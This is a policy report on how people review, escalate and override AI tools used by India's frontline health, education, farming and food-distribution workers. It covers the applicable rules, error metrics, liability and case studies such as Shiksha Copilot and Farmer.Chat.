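# Human review, escalation and override in AI tools used by India's public services

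## Frontline workers, their AI tools and the places where a person can step in

Public programmes in India now give artificial intelligence (AI) tools to many of the people who deliver government services, such as village health workers, nurses, teachers, farm advisers, and the staff who hand out food and pensions. One tool analyses the sound of a cough for signs of tuberculosis. Another answers farmers' questions aloud in the local language, and others compare a fingerprint or a face with an identity record before a family collects its grain. Officials usually promise that a person stays in charge. This is commonly called a human in the loop, meaning that a named person reviews, confirms or can change an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. The protection this gives depends a good deal on who that person is, because a village volunteer and a government doctor can do very different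 things about a wrong answer.

### The workers and what they may decide

In health, the chain begins with the Accredited Social Health Activist (ASHA), a woman who lives in the village she serves, normally one for every 1,000 people. Under the National Rural Health Mission's 2013 *Guidelines for Community Processes*, she should have schooling up to the eighth class. A new ASHA gets eight days of induction and then twenty days of training in her first eighteen months; NHM Assam's *Community Processes Operational Guidelines* for 2024–26 give the same figures. The Mission calls her an "honorary volunteer" and limits her ordinary work to three or four hours a day, on four or five days a week. She visits homes, putting pregnant women, newborns and malnourished children first, and treats minor illnesses such as diarrhoea from a drug kit, following protocols she has learned. She refers anything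 more serious to a clinic, often travelling with the patient. She can urge a family to go but cannot diagnose or admit anyone to hospital.

Most of her pay comes by the task. The central government adds a fixed monthly sum, which it raised in 2025 from ₹2,000 to ₹3,500 (about $40), as Onmanorama (2025) reported. The raise may not have reached everyone: in September 2026 Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir ASHA Workers Get Rs 3,000 Assured Monthly Incentive, Assembly Told* still put the payment for routine work in that territory at ₹2,000. States top this up by very different amounts. A list laid before the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, has ₹1,500 a month for Uttar Pradesh and ₹6,750 for Telangana. Payments can also run weeks late, according to Millennium Post's *Is AI replacing ASHA workers?*

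The ASHA's nearest clinical supervisor is the Auxiliary Nurse-Midwife (ANM), a salaried worker who usually holds a two-year diploma. The ANM vaccinates, does antenatal checks, looks for pregnancy complications and makes joint home visits with ASHAs. A separate ASHA facilitator gives about twenty ASHAs practical support and refills their drug kits.

The Community Health Officer (CHO) leads this team and runs the local health centre, which serves about 5,000 people. Most CHOs are nurses, and some are practitioners of Ayurveda, the traditional Indian system of medicine; all take a six-month certificate course. In a recruitment notice, NHM Assam (2025) offered ₹27,500 a month and up to ₹15,000 more for performance. Under the National Health Mission's *Induction Training Module for Community Health Officers*, the CHO examines patients, runs basic tests, dispenses medicines and gives first-level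 treatment according to standard guidelines. The CHO refers high-risk pregnancies and emergencies to a higher facility. The CHO also refers people who screen positive for a long-term disease, because a doctor has to confirm the diagnosis and start treatment. The CHO may consult the medical officer, the doctor at the larger primary health centre, by phone or video even about a skin rash, and leave the treatment decision to that doctor.

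The anganwadi worker runs a village childcare and nutrition centre. She weighs children, keeps their growth charts and hands out take-home rations, and she now enters her records in a government smartphone app. She too is officially an honorary worker. The central government pays her ₹4,500 a month, a rate it last raised in 2018, plus a ₹500 incentive, as Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Pays Rs 600 Monthly Top-Up to Anganwadi Workers* reported in August 2026. Her total pay also varies by state. News On AIR's *Uttar Pradesh Government Increases Honorarium of Anganwadi Workers and Helpers* (2026) put the new total in that state at ₹12,000. Her supervisor may once have done the same job, since the government reserves half of supervisor posts for anganwadi workers.

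Outside this chain, some workers have more room for judgement than others. A hospital nurse can begin emergency care and call a doctor, but otherwise follows the doctor's orders. A teacher decides how to teach a lesson, but not what the syllabus contains. A farm adviser makes recommendations, but the farmer decides. The ration dealer, a licensed shopkeeper who distributes government grain for a commission, probably has the least freedom. The dealer can hand over only what the state's list and the machine on the counter allow, and cannot add a name to the list.

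### The tools in use in late 2026

The largest official figures are for eSanjeevani, the national telemedicine service, through which CHOs connect patients to remote doctors. It passed 500 million consultations on 15 September 2026 and handles 250,000 to 300,000 a day, according to IANS's *India's 'eSanjeevani' crosses 50 crore teleconsultations* (2026). Since 2023 the service has included software that puts the patient's complaints into a structured form and suggests possible diagnoses to the doctor. Wadhwani AI, the non-profit institute that works on the software with the health ministry, lists 31 diagnoses that the software covers.

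The headline figures do not make clear how often doctors see such a suggestion. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the software supported 282 million consultations between April 2023 and November 2025, but that a suggested diagnosis helped 12 million patients, or about 4%. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *AI Based Diagnostic Tools in Healthcare* (2025), a written reply to Parliament, claims only "standardized data capture" as a benefit for the same 282 million. Most of these consultations may therefore have included no AI diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject.

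Screening tools look for a disease in people who do not yet have a diagnosis, and they have reached far fewer people. By the end of November 2025, according to the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, health workers had used the cough tool on more than 162,000 people, and a tool that checks retinal photographs for damage from diabetes had reached 7,100 patients in 38 facilities. A year later, oral cancer screening with AI was running in nine states, according to webindia123's *India advancing AI tools for Non-Communicable Disease detection*. Some of this equipment goes straight to ASHAs. *How AI Diagnostics Are Reaching India's Frontline Health Workers* (2026), from the government's policy think-tank NITI Aayog, describes AffEx, a briefcase-sized kit with an AI stethoscope and a cough test that has been used to screen more than 50,000 people in six states. NITI Aayog notes that there are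 no public figures on how many of the people flagged by the kit turned out to be ill.

Question-answering tools are chatbots and voice services. Several states have health chatbots on WhatsApp. In Bihar, an AI farm-advice service is open to more than 750,000 smallholders, according to Aadil (2026) of MSC, a consultancy that helped design it. That figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they use the service. Emergency-sorting tools read patients' messages and move those that look urgent to the front of a nurse's queue.

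Identity checks and eligibility scoring differ from all of these because their output can itself be a refusal. An identity check compares a fingerprint or face with a stored record, and a failed match can stop someone from collecting a payment or a bag of grain. Eligibility scoring searches records for people or claims that look doubtful. The national hospital insurance scheme, for example, uses AI to detect suspicious transactions. Even a small error rate can affect many people. Aadil gives the example of a 1% error in the public food programme, which covers about 800 million people, so about eight million would get a wrong result.

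AI tools have spread unevenly, and the Press Information Bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026) acknowledges that their adoption in health is low.

### Five points at which a person can act

A person can approve a tool's content before anyone uses it, confirm a flag, answer questions the tool cannot, overrule an output, or correct a decision after it has done harm. An invented case illustrates the first four. Meena is seven months pregnant, and her feet and hands have begun to swell. Her ASHA carries a phone with a health chatbot and an app that scores the risk of complications.

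The earliest human decision in the case came months before, when a doctor in the state health department read the chatbot's draft answer on swelling. The draft answer was that swelling is normal in late pregnancy and the woman should rest. That is true of most swollen feet, but swelling of the hands or face, a bad headache or blurred vision can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure. The doctor added that any of these signs calls for a blood pressure check the same day. This kind of approval takes little work per user, because one correction reaches every ASHA who asks, but so does any mistake the doctor overlooks.

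The ASHA follows the advice, measures Meena's blood pressure with a digital cuff and enters the reading. The app flags her as high risk. The flag only prompts a second check, so the ANM comes, repeats the measurement after Meena has rested, tests her urine for protein, and confirms or clears the flag. This step catches false alarms, but it doesn't help a woman whom the app wrongly classed as healthy, because nobody sends the ANM to see her.

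Meena then asks whether to keep taking tablets a private doctor gave her. The chatbot has no approved answer, so it forwards the question to the ANM. She does not know the tablets either and passes the question to the CHO, who calls the medical officer. This is escalation, which means passing a case or question from the tool or a frontline worker to someone with more training or authority. It works only if an answer comes back in time to be useful.

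Two days later Meena arrives at the health centre with a headache. Her blood pressure is just under the level at which the software raises an alarm, so it lists her for routine follow-up. The CHO remembers how low Meena's readings were early in the pregnancy and sees that her face is now puffy. She marks the case as an emergency, arranges transport to the hospital and writes down why. This is an override, a person's recorded decision to set aside the tool's output. Without the record, nobody could later count how often staff disagreed with the software or find out who was right. A nurse can also override the software by cancelling an alarm, and a mistake then can leave a sick patient waiting.

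Correction happens after an automated decision has taken effect. Suppose a computer match between two databases wrongly marks a widow as dead and her pension stops. No official checked the decision beforehand, and by the time she complains she has already lost money. Someone now has to find the entry, reverse it and pay what she missed. An exception procedure, which gives people another way to get a service when an automated check fails, can prevent some of this harm. For example, a ration shop can keep a paper register for customers whose fingerprints the scanner cannot read. Aadil argues that every high-stakes system should have simple human appeal routes, with logs and review, from the design stage.

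### How to count a tool's mistakes

A reviewer's workload depends on how often the tool is wrong and whether its errors are false alarms or missed cases. The National Health Mission tells community health officers (CHOs) to expect complications in about 15% of pregnancies. The table below applies that rate to 100 pregnant women and adds invented results for a risk-scoring app.

| | Complication | No complication | Total |
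|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 68 | 71 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 12 of 15, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 68 of 85, also 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It is only 12 of 29, or 41%, so an ANM who follows up every flag will find that more than half are false alarms.

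Precision also falls as a condition gets rarer, even if the tool does not change. If a complication affects 1 woman in 100, the same app used on 1,000 women would flag 8 of the 10 true cases and 198 healthy women, a precision of about 4%.

The cut-off is the score above which a tool flags a case. Paper forms have cut-offs too. ASHAs fill in a health checklist for adults of 30 and over, and people who score 4 or more get priority for screening. Lowering the cut-off catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. If a lower cut-off caught 14 of the 15 true cases in the table but also flagged 34 healthy women, the app would miss one case instead of three, and the ANM would have to make 48 visits instead of 29.

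None of these measures covers the reviewer, who can also be wrong. Reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In Meena's case, this would have meant the CHO noticing her puffy face but sending her home because the screen showed "routine follow-up".

### Time, information and authority

These arrangements work only if the reviewer has time to look at the case, information that the machine lacks, and authority to change the outcome.

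Time is short almost everywhere in this system. The guidelines give an ASHA up to two hours a day for home visits. The AffEx kit takes a little under ten minutes a person, so about twelve screenings would fill that time. A CHO's area has roughly 1,850 people over 30, all of whom the National Health Mission counts for yearly hypertension and diabetes screening. A tool with a specificity of 80% could produce as many as 370 false alarms among them. CNA's *From coughs to X-rays* (2026) describes the difficulty of expanding such tools as fitting them into "already stretched workers' routines". Workers who are paid by the task also earn nothing for checking flags unless the programme lists checking as a paid task.

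A second opinion needs new information to differ from the first. The ANM in the example had a new blood pressure reading and a urine test. With only the app's score, she would have had no basis for disagreeing. A remote doctor who has only the form on the screen is in a similar position, since the software has read the same form. The doctor has to question the patient to learn more. ASHAs often know things that no form records, such as which household stopped trusting the clinic after a difficult birth. "A chatbot cannot notice what goes unsaid," Shweta Raj, an ASHA in Delhi, told Millennium Post.

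The workers who know most about a household tend to have the least power over the result. An ASHA who doubts the app can only urge Meena to go to the health centre, whereas the CHO can send her to hospital. The gap is wider at the ration shop. The dealer may have known a customer for twenty years, which is better evidence of her identity than a worn fingerprint, but can give her grain only if an exception procedure lets the dealer record that and issue it.

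## What Indian rules say about who must decide

Indian rules give authority over a machine's output mainly to doctors. The Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020 reserve prescriptions and individual medical advice for registered doctors, and doctors who ignore the guidelines risk punishment. Later texts on AI recommend human oversight but do not require it. Teachers, farm advisers and ration dealers have only general principles to follow, except where particular ration and identity schemes have rules for handling exceptions.

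Officials often use "human oversight" to mean three different things. Under a duty to decide, the output has no effect until a professional has made the decision, as when a doctor writes the prescription. A duty to allow intervention is weaker, because the output can take effect by itself as long as a professional can stop or change it. A right to contest lets the affected person require someone to review the decision. A programme can meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, a pension office may have an official who can reverse any automatic stoppage, but give a widow wrongly marked as dead in a database no way to reach that official.

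### The rule for doctors

Under the Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, which the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare published on 25 March 2020, AI-based platforms "are not allowed to counsel the patients or prescribe any medicines". Software may help a doctor assess, diagnose or manage a patient, but the doctor has to deliver the final advice or prescription directly. The diagnosis software in eSanjeevani is consistent with this duty to decide because its suggestions go to the doctor.

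The ban may not cover some of the health chatbots now in use. The guidelines define counselling as specific advice to a patient, such as what someone on a cancer drug should avoid. They treat general messages about diet, hygiene or vaccination as health education, which the ban does not mention. A chatbot that lists the warning signs of pre-eclampsia for all pregnant women is probably providing health education, but one that tells Meena her own swelling is harmless is counselling her. The ban also appears in a section on platforms that connect patients with a network of doctors, so it may not apply to a WhatsApp service that has no doctors. Because the ban concerns advice to patients, it is also unclear whether it applies when a chatbot advises an ASHA and she repeats the advice to Meena.

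The guidelines give health workers a supporting role. The category covers nurses, ANMs, mid-level practitioners such as CHOs, and any other worker the authorities designate. An ASHA would need that designation. The worker sees the patient and judges whether the case needs a remote doctor, which is the main decision the guidelines leave to her. She then obtains consent and describes the problem in detail. After the consultation, she hands over the medicines the doctor has prescribed and reinforces the doctor's advice. In an emergency, she gives first aid on the doctor's instructions and arranges the referral.

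The doctor can end the consultation at any point, ask for tests, or insist on an in-person examination. A doctor who prescribes without at least a provisional diagnosis commits professional misconduct. The patient can also end the consultation, and the doctor may not insist on a remote one if the patient is willing to travel.

These duties have legal force because the regulator attached the guidelines to the 2002 code of medical ethics. Khaitan & Co (2020), a law firm, raised a doubt about this within a week, noting that nobody seemed to have amended the body of the code to mention its new appendix. The next month, the regulator described the guidelines as "an integral part" of the code in the Medical Council of India's *Frequently Asked Questions on Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020). The regulator can also blacklist a platform that breaks the rules, after which no doctor may use it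 for telemedicine. This is a serious threat to a company that sells consultations, but it has no effect on a chatbot that operates without doctors.

### Guidance without penalties

On paper, patients get more generous treatment from the *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023), issued by the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the national body for medical research. The guidelines call for humans to keep "complete control" of medical decisions and warn that a model is riskier without a human in the loop. Patients may refuse AI, and neither the government nor a health professional may pressure them to accept it. If the software and the doctor disagree, the patient should have both options. That respects the patient's choice, but it could leave someone with no medical training to decide alone which is right.

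The ICMR guidelines are voluntary. Their opening notice says that developers, doctors and institutions "may" follow them. Ethics committees use them to review research proposals, so the guidelines probably have more influence while a tool is being tested than after a state has bought it.

The India AI Governance Guidelines, published by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology in November 2025, apply to every sector. Of their seven principles, "People first" includes human oversight, and "Accountability" means that responsibility is clearly assigned. Another principle puts responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint", other things being equal. The ministry holds that existing laws can handle most AI risks and that India does not immediately need a separate AI law. Chaudhuri and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Can India's AI promise reach everyone?* that the government still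 has to put audits, impact assessments and compulsory incident reports into practice. They also want independent researchers to see the audit trails.

Departments already cite these principles as if they were law. In August 2026 the Ministry of Minority Affairs, which uses AI in services for Haj pilgrims, told Parliament that it complied with statutory and regulatory standards. According to ANI's *Minority Affairs Ministry Integrates AI for Better Governance* (2026), the ministry included the AI Governance Guidelines among those standards. A pilgrim who gets a wrong answer cannot learn from the ministry's statement who would review it.

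The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (SAHI, 2026) is more detailed. One of its principles is that "humans must always remain in control". The strategy recommends sorting tools by the harm they could do. Software that supports clinical decisions could then face strict oversight, possibly including a human in the loop, while administrative tools would face very little.

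Sorting AI tools by risk this way could leave insurance decisions with too little review. SAHI lists claims management among the low and moderate-risk uses of AI. Yet in the preface, the committee's chairman, Sunil Kumar Barnwal, names eligibility decisions and insurance claims alongside diagnosis as areas where AI must be accurate and explainable. A wrongly rejected claim can keep a patient out of hospital just as a wrong diagnosis can. If officials class claims software as administrative, its refusals would get the lightest review.

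SAHI is also optional. The ministry describes it as a guiding framework "rather than a prescriptive or centralised mandate", and health is a state responsibility. A state can adopt the principle of human control and decide for itself what a CHO or an ANM must check.

Binding rules on AI do not look close. A minister told Parliament that India's AI summit would produce recommendations, not immediate binding regulations (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Chaudhuri and Banerjee mention a December 2025 bill that would require bias audits and impose penalties. An individual member, not the government, introduced the bill, and it had not become law when they wrote in July 2026. The electronics ministry had promised a consultation paper by early November 2026 but delayed it, citing developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation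 paper delayed*, 2026).

### Device licences and data protection

Under the Medical Devices Rules of 2017, a company needs a licence to make or import a medical device for the Indian market. DistilINFO, a health technology news site, reports that this includes AI-powered devices and that applicants submit quality-management documents and, where relevant, certificates for the software version. These duties fall on the manufacturer or importer. A licence can give a community health officer some reason to trust a screening tool, but it does not determine whether she may overrule it.

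The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers the information that goes into a decision. The government began bringing it into force in November 2025, when it notified the detailed rules, but the main duties and rights start only in May 2027. Under section 8, an organisation that is likely to use personal data for a decision about someone will then have to make sure the data is complete, accurate and consistent. People will also be able to complain about how an organisation has handled their data. The Act could then support a complaint from a widow whose pension was stopped because she was wrongly recorded as dead, but it would not give her a general right to have a person retake a decision that a computer made.

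### The "human-led AI" reports of July 2026

In July 2026 Renascence, a customer-service consultancy, reported that India had "formally adopted" a human-led AI model for digital public services, in which AI would support civil servants and frontline workers instead of replacing them. Renascence credited the story to the Digital Watch Observatory, which follows digital policy, and named no ministry, order or law.

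Several official statements from that year fit the description. In February the government said that AI was there "to augment human capacity rather than replace it", according to IANS's *AI driving India's rural transformation via participatory governance tools*. On 2 July the minister Jitendra Singh closed a national e-governance conference by urging governments to use AI intelligently and not just adopt it, as Prokerala's *'Don't just adopt AI, use it intelligently', says Jitendra Singh* (2026) reported. Days later, at a United Nations meeting in Geneva, another minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, called for human oversight of AI, according to ANI's *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026). Any of these could have prompted the report. They are speeches and press statements, so departments don't have to comply with them and citizens can't enforce them.

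The government has made one practical change along these lines, in its national complaints system. Complaints there have risen from 200,000 to 2.5 million a year. Officials were closing a high share of them, but many complainants remained dissatisfied. ANI's *AI-HI Hybrid Model for Grievance Redressal* (2026) describes the response, a combination of AI and what Jitendra Singh calls "HI", or human intelligence. Singh had already told this story at the AI summit, where he also argued that a human doctor reassures patients in AI-assisted telemedicine, according to Indian Grapevine's *Artificial Intelligence can substitute everything, but it cannot substitute integrity*. The change puts complainants back in touch with a person, but it does not require anyone to review an AI output before it takes effect.

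### Which text imposes which duty

| Text | A professional must decide | A professional must be able to intervene | The affected person can contest | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, 2020 | Yes, for prescriptions and individual advice | Yes, the doctor can stop, ask for more or see the patient | In part: platforms must handle grievances | Binding on doctors; platforms risk blacklisting |
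| ICMR ethical guidelines, 2023 | Recommended | Recommended | In part: the patient may refuse AI and hear both opinions | Voluntary |
| India AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Not among the seven principles | A general principle of human oversight | A general principle of accountability | Voluntary |
| SAHI, 2026 | A general principle of human control | Recommended according to risk | In part: recommends tracing liability after harm | Voluntary |
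| Medical Devices Rules, 2017 (licensing) | No | No | No | Binding on makers and importers |
| Data protection Act, 2023, and rules | No | No | In part: complaints about data | Binding on organisations that process data, but the main duties and rights start only in May 2027 |

These texts are weakest on the right to contest a decision. A patient can refuse a tool or complain about a platform, but none of the texts gives her a clear right to a new decision from a named person within a fixed time.

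### Who answers for a mistake

The rules are clearest for doctors. A doctor who prescribes remotely has the same professional accountability as in a face-to-face consultation. Under the telemedicine guidelines, a doctor who asks a colleague for advice remains responsible for the treatment. Software can hardly take on more responsibility than a colleague, so a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion from it is very probably responsible for that decision. ICMR adds that an AI tool, like any other diagnostic tool, cannot be held accountable.

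The number of doctors this affects is unclear because the government's two counts differ. SAHI reports AI diagnosis suggestions in all the eSanjeevani consultations that the software supported, far more than the 12 million patients in the other count.

The answer is much less certain for other health workers. Suppose the CHO had relied on the screen and sent Meena home as a routine case, and Meena had suffered a seizure that night. The telemedicine guidelines list a health worker's tasks but attach no penalty to them. SAHI recommends dividing liability among the developer, the organisation that deployed the tool, the service provider and the user, depending on who caused the harm. Investigators would judge each case on its technical and clinical facts. They might blame the company for a poor model, the state for a badly chosen cut-off, or the CHO for ignoring a puffy face. The state doctor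 who approved the chatbot's answer on swelling does not clearly belong to any of SAHI's four groups.

SAHI has no separate rule for the reverse case, in which the app correctly raises an alarm and the CHO cancels it. But it bases liability on compliance with established standards, so a lawyer could argue that following an approved tool is the compliant choice. Workers who expect this argument have a reason to accept the tool's output even when they doubt it, and supervisors who fear blame may feel the same. SAHI's recommendations on accountability include no protection for a worker who overrules a tool in good faith and records why.

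Records would help to settle such cases. Doctors must keep a log of each remote consultation, along with the reports, images and data they used, but the requirement does not cover their reasons for rejecting the software's suggestion. An investigator might therefore find the software's output and the doctor's prescription, but no explanation of why they differ.

### Should review be compulsory?

Chaudhuri and Banerjee argue that algorithms that learn from skewed data can repeat existing discrimination on a large scale, and that the people they harm have the least power to object, so a person should still decide what to do when a model flags a district for malnutrition. On fairness, Renascence adds that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily if they believe that someone accountable took part in it. The complaints system gives this some support, though the evidence is a minister's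 account and not a controlled comparison. The system also shows a risk, because a person whose only job is to reassure can make a bad decision easier to accept without improving it.

The main objection to requiring a doctor to confirm every output is that patients must wait when no doctor is available. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare built its telemedicine service partly because many rural areas lack doctors, and its document *eSanjeevani* also describes district hospitals as overburdened. Out of a similar concern, SAHI favours graded oversight so that safety does not become an "unintended hurdle to innovation". ICTworks, a site on technology and development, contrasts this stance with the precaution-first approach of the World Health Organization and the European Union.

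Where a reviewer exists, review can still become a formality. In an invented example, ten health centres each send five cases a day to the same doctor. At five minutes a case, she needs more than four hours. If she has one hour, she can spend 72 seconds on each case. She could press "confirm" in that time, and the programme could report that a doctor had reviewed every case, but she would hardly have time to question the patient.

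A uniform rule on when a person must review an AI tool's recommendation would be a poor one, because much depends on what happens to the person affected during the wait. If a tool recommends urgent care, the worker can send the patient to hospital at once and a doctor can review the case later. If a tool recommends stopping a pension, however, the office can keep paying while an official checks the record. The pensioner loses nothing by the delay, so compulsory review before the stoppage is easy to justify.

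Screening is harder because the dangerous error is failing to flag a patient who needs care. In the earlier table, reviewing every unflagged case would mean 71 extra checks to find three women with complications, more than twice the work of following up the 29 flags. It would take less work to let any worried health worker or patient demand a second look, whatever the score. The telemedicine guidelines already let a health worker call a doctor on her own judgement, but there is no guarantee that one will answer.

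## Approving content before workers use it: lesson plans and farm advice

When a programme has too few reviewers to check every output, it can have them review content in advance. Experts approve the documents, answers or lesson plans that a tool will use, and workers then use the tool without waiting for a reviewer. The doctor who corrected the chatbot's answer on swelling, months before Meena's ASHA read it, did this kind of review.

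The protection this gives depends on what the experts approve. If they approve a finished lesson plan, the teacher receives the same text the experts read. But when they approve only a textbook or a crop manual, software still picks passages from it and writes an answer, which nobody checks before it goes out.

### How software answers from an approved collection

Many of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives what it finds to a language model, an AI that writes text. Dennison, Ahtisham and colleagues (2025), in *Shiksha Copilot*, describe how this works in a lesson-planning tool in Karnataka's government schools. The developers turned textbooks for four subjects into machine-readable text and cut it into chunks of a few hundred words. Another program converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents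 its meaning, and filed it under its chapter. When someone asks for a plan on the reflection of light, the software finds the chunks closest in meaning to the request and adds them to the model's instructions, and the model writes the plan.

Experts control only what goes into the collection. The search can still pick the wrong passage, and the model can misstate a passage or add something from its general training.

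Developers decide how much the model may add, and they seem to allow less where mistakes are more dangerous. Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*, found this in eight non-profit projects in education, health, farming and law, seven of which work in India. The health chatbots answered only from verified documents, while Shiksha Copilot took its lessons from the prescribed textbooks but let the model suggest extra activities. The researchers interviewed ten AI developers and seven subject experts in June and July 2025, then sent each project a summary to correct. The interviewees had built or run these tools, and two of the researchers had helped to develop three of them, so the study is better evidence of how teams organise review than of how often the tools are wrong.

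### Lesson plans in Karnataka

The Shiksha Copilot pilot ran from December 2024 to March 2025 with 1,043 teachers of grades 5 to 10. A partner organisation chose 23 curators, a mix of experienced teachers and student teachers, all with a degree in the subject they reviewed. The model drafted learning objectives, which the curators corrected. It then used the corrected objectives to write a lesson plan in English, and the curators checked it block by block. A translation model turned the approved plan into Kannada, the state's main language, and a second group of curators corrected the translation.

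The objectives needed the most expert attention in English. For the lesson on reflection, the model listed basic definitions but left out image formation and types of mirror. Once curators had corrected the objectives, the plans needed little work. Curators changed 314 of 7,744 English blocks, or 4.1%, and about 70% of those changes were only to formatting. The more serious corrections were often to multiple-choice questions with wrong answers.

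Curators changed far more in the Kannada plans than in the English ones. In the 26 Kannada plans that Dennison and colleagues analysed, they changed 94.4% of the blocks, almost always because of the language. The translation had used the word for spectacles instead of mirrors, and "uniformity" instead of symmetry. The sample is small, but the gap between the two languages is far too large to put down to chance. A programme that tested only its English plans would have badly underestimated the editing needed.

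A low edit rate can mean that the drafts were good or that reviewers were lenient or missed errors. There is no way to tell which here, because only one curator reviewed each plan. Individual curators changed between 0% and 16.67% of the English blocks, and differences between curators accounted for nearly four times as much of this variation as differences between subjects.

Teachers then made their own copies of the approved plans, which they could edit by hand without changing anyone else's copy. The partner organisation gave 146 of the more active teachers extra features that let them have the AI rewrite a plan, generate a new one or answer questions in a chat. The teacher was the only reviewer of this AI output.

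Teachers edited only 85 of 5,542 copies on the platform, about 1.5%. In interviews, however, experienced teachers described adapting the plans in their heads. Many also needed a written plan mainly because their superiors demanded one for the files. "Actually, we teach much more than what's written down," said a teacher with 18 years' experience. The logs are therefore a poor measure of how critically teachers read the plans.

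The time savings are clearer. In surveys before and after the pilot, 406 teachers reported spending an average of two hours less per week on lesson planning, and the more active users saved about 2.6 hours. These figures are teachers' own estimates, with no comparison group. The pilot did not measure whether pupils learned more.

### The cost of reviewing every plan

Covering a whole curriculum takes much more work than the pilot did. Dennison and colleagues report in their interview study that each state using the tool needs teachers to check about 800 plans for each of six grades, or about 4,800 in total. At an assumed 15 minutes per plan, the review would take 1,200 hours per state, or about 52 hours for each member of a team of 23.

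Approving content in advance saves a lot of work only when many people reuse it. The pilot's teachers made 5,542 copies of lesson plans in a few months. If the software had instead written a new plan for each request, and someone had spent 15 minutes checking each one, the checks would have taken about 1,390 hours, slightly more than the 1,200 hours for advance review. If 10,000 teachers used the tool at the same rate, the checks would take about 13,300 hours, while advance review would still take 1,200.

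The 15-minute figure may be too low for Kannada, where curators rewrote nearly every block, and a second reader for each plan would double the total. Reviewers also have to repeat the work whenever the curriculum changes, which is hard to predict. A new state adds its own textbooks and rules. Telangana, for example, requires a different plan format from Karnataka's. A subject expert told the interviewers that this continuing effort threatened the project's long-term survival. Philanthropic grants paid for curation in the pilot, so a state that adopts the tool would need a permanent budget for it. The state could reduce the repeat work by recording which textbook pages each plan depends on and reviewing only the plans whose pages have changed.

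### Farm advice

Farmers' questions are harder to prepare for than a school syllabus, because the right answer can depend on the district, soil, season and seed variety. Farmer.Chat, a service from the non-profit Digital Green, at first answered questions by retrieving material from a document and video collection. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, describe a collection of expert-vetted research papers, training manuals, crop guidelines and videos, along with information on banned chemicals. They reported that the service successfully answered more than 75% of queries, but their study concentrated on Kenya, and some of the answers counted may have been wrong.

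Digital Green's head of products told Rajaram, in *Ask, and they receive*, that the service has since added "direct inference", which lets the model answer some questions that the approved content does not cover. He gave the example of a farmer who has used one pesticide and wants another recommendation. This makes the service more useful, but it removes expert approval from answers that, if wrong, can ruin a crop or poison someone. Pests and diseases account for about 30% of queries, and Farmer.Chat has more than 160,000 users in India.

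A state can insist on a stricter arrangement. The government of Andhra Pradesh promotes natural farming and does not want the service to recommend chemicals. A Farmer.Chat expert told the interviewers that the database for farmers there holds only the state's own documents, and that the software never uses the general collection. It is unclear whether direct inference is also switched off there.

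Digital Green has also tried training a model on expert-approved facts. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for Bihar. Four experts with five to ten years' experience scored and corrected AI answers to farmers' questions. They gave priority to common questions, since about 20% of question types make up 70% of the volume. Two reviewers independently scored a fifth of the answers, and a senior agronomist settled serious disagreements. The team excluded any answer that recommended a banned pesticide or left out a required safety instruction. Software then split nearly 12,000 approved answers into about 110,000 short facts, such as a single dose of fertiliser and the day to apply it.

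In tests, training GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, on approved facts did not make it repeat them reliably. After training, its answers included 50% of the approved facts, up from 26%, but the share of its statements that matched an approved fact fell from 64% to 53%. Unmatched statements may still be true, but no expert has approved them.

The trained system contradicted the approved facts on 1.4% of 200 pesticide questions, compared with 3.2% for untrained models. That is about three contradictions against six, too few to establish a real difference. The test also does not measure the error rate for farmers in the field. Singh and colleagues consider it necessary to flag uncertain answers for an expert, but they do not report how often Farmer.Chat hands a question to a person. Many smallholders put their questions to an extension worker, the local farm adviser, because they are less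 likely to own a smartphone. The extension worker can catch a bad answer before passing it on.

The central government's Kisan e-Mitra is a narrower tool, a voice chatbot that mainly answers questions about PM-KISAN, the national income-support scheme for farmers. The public figures are usage counts, and they are hard to reconcile. In April 2025, Construction World's *Kisan e-Mitra and IoT-Enabled Systems Boost Agricultural Productivity* reported more than 9.2 million queries answered in total and over 20,000 a day. In December, New Kerala's *India's AI Agri-Revolution* reported a total of 9.3 million and over 8,000 a day. Even at the lower rate, the total should have grown by nearly two million in those eight months.

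The counts of answered queries also don't show whether farmers with missing payments received their money. Wadhwani AI's *Empowering millions of Indian farmers with instant AI chatbot support* credits the chatbot with speeding up the handling of complaints, but a missing payment may need an official to correct a record, so a farmer can get a prompt reply and still have no money. It is unclear who approves the chatbot's answers, or when it sends a farmer to an official.

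Bharat-VISTAAR, which the government launched in February 2026, covers farming advice and government schemes. Farmers can phone it and speak to an AI assistant named Bharati. The finance minister said in her budget speech, quoted by Firstpost, that the tool would use the "package on agricultural practices" of the Indian Council of Agricultural Research. Its advice should therefore start from material that government scientists have already approved. Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers* reported that the service worked in Hindi and English at launch and included ten central schemes. These details don't show how accurate the service is.

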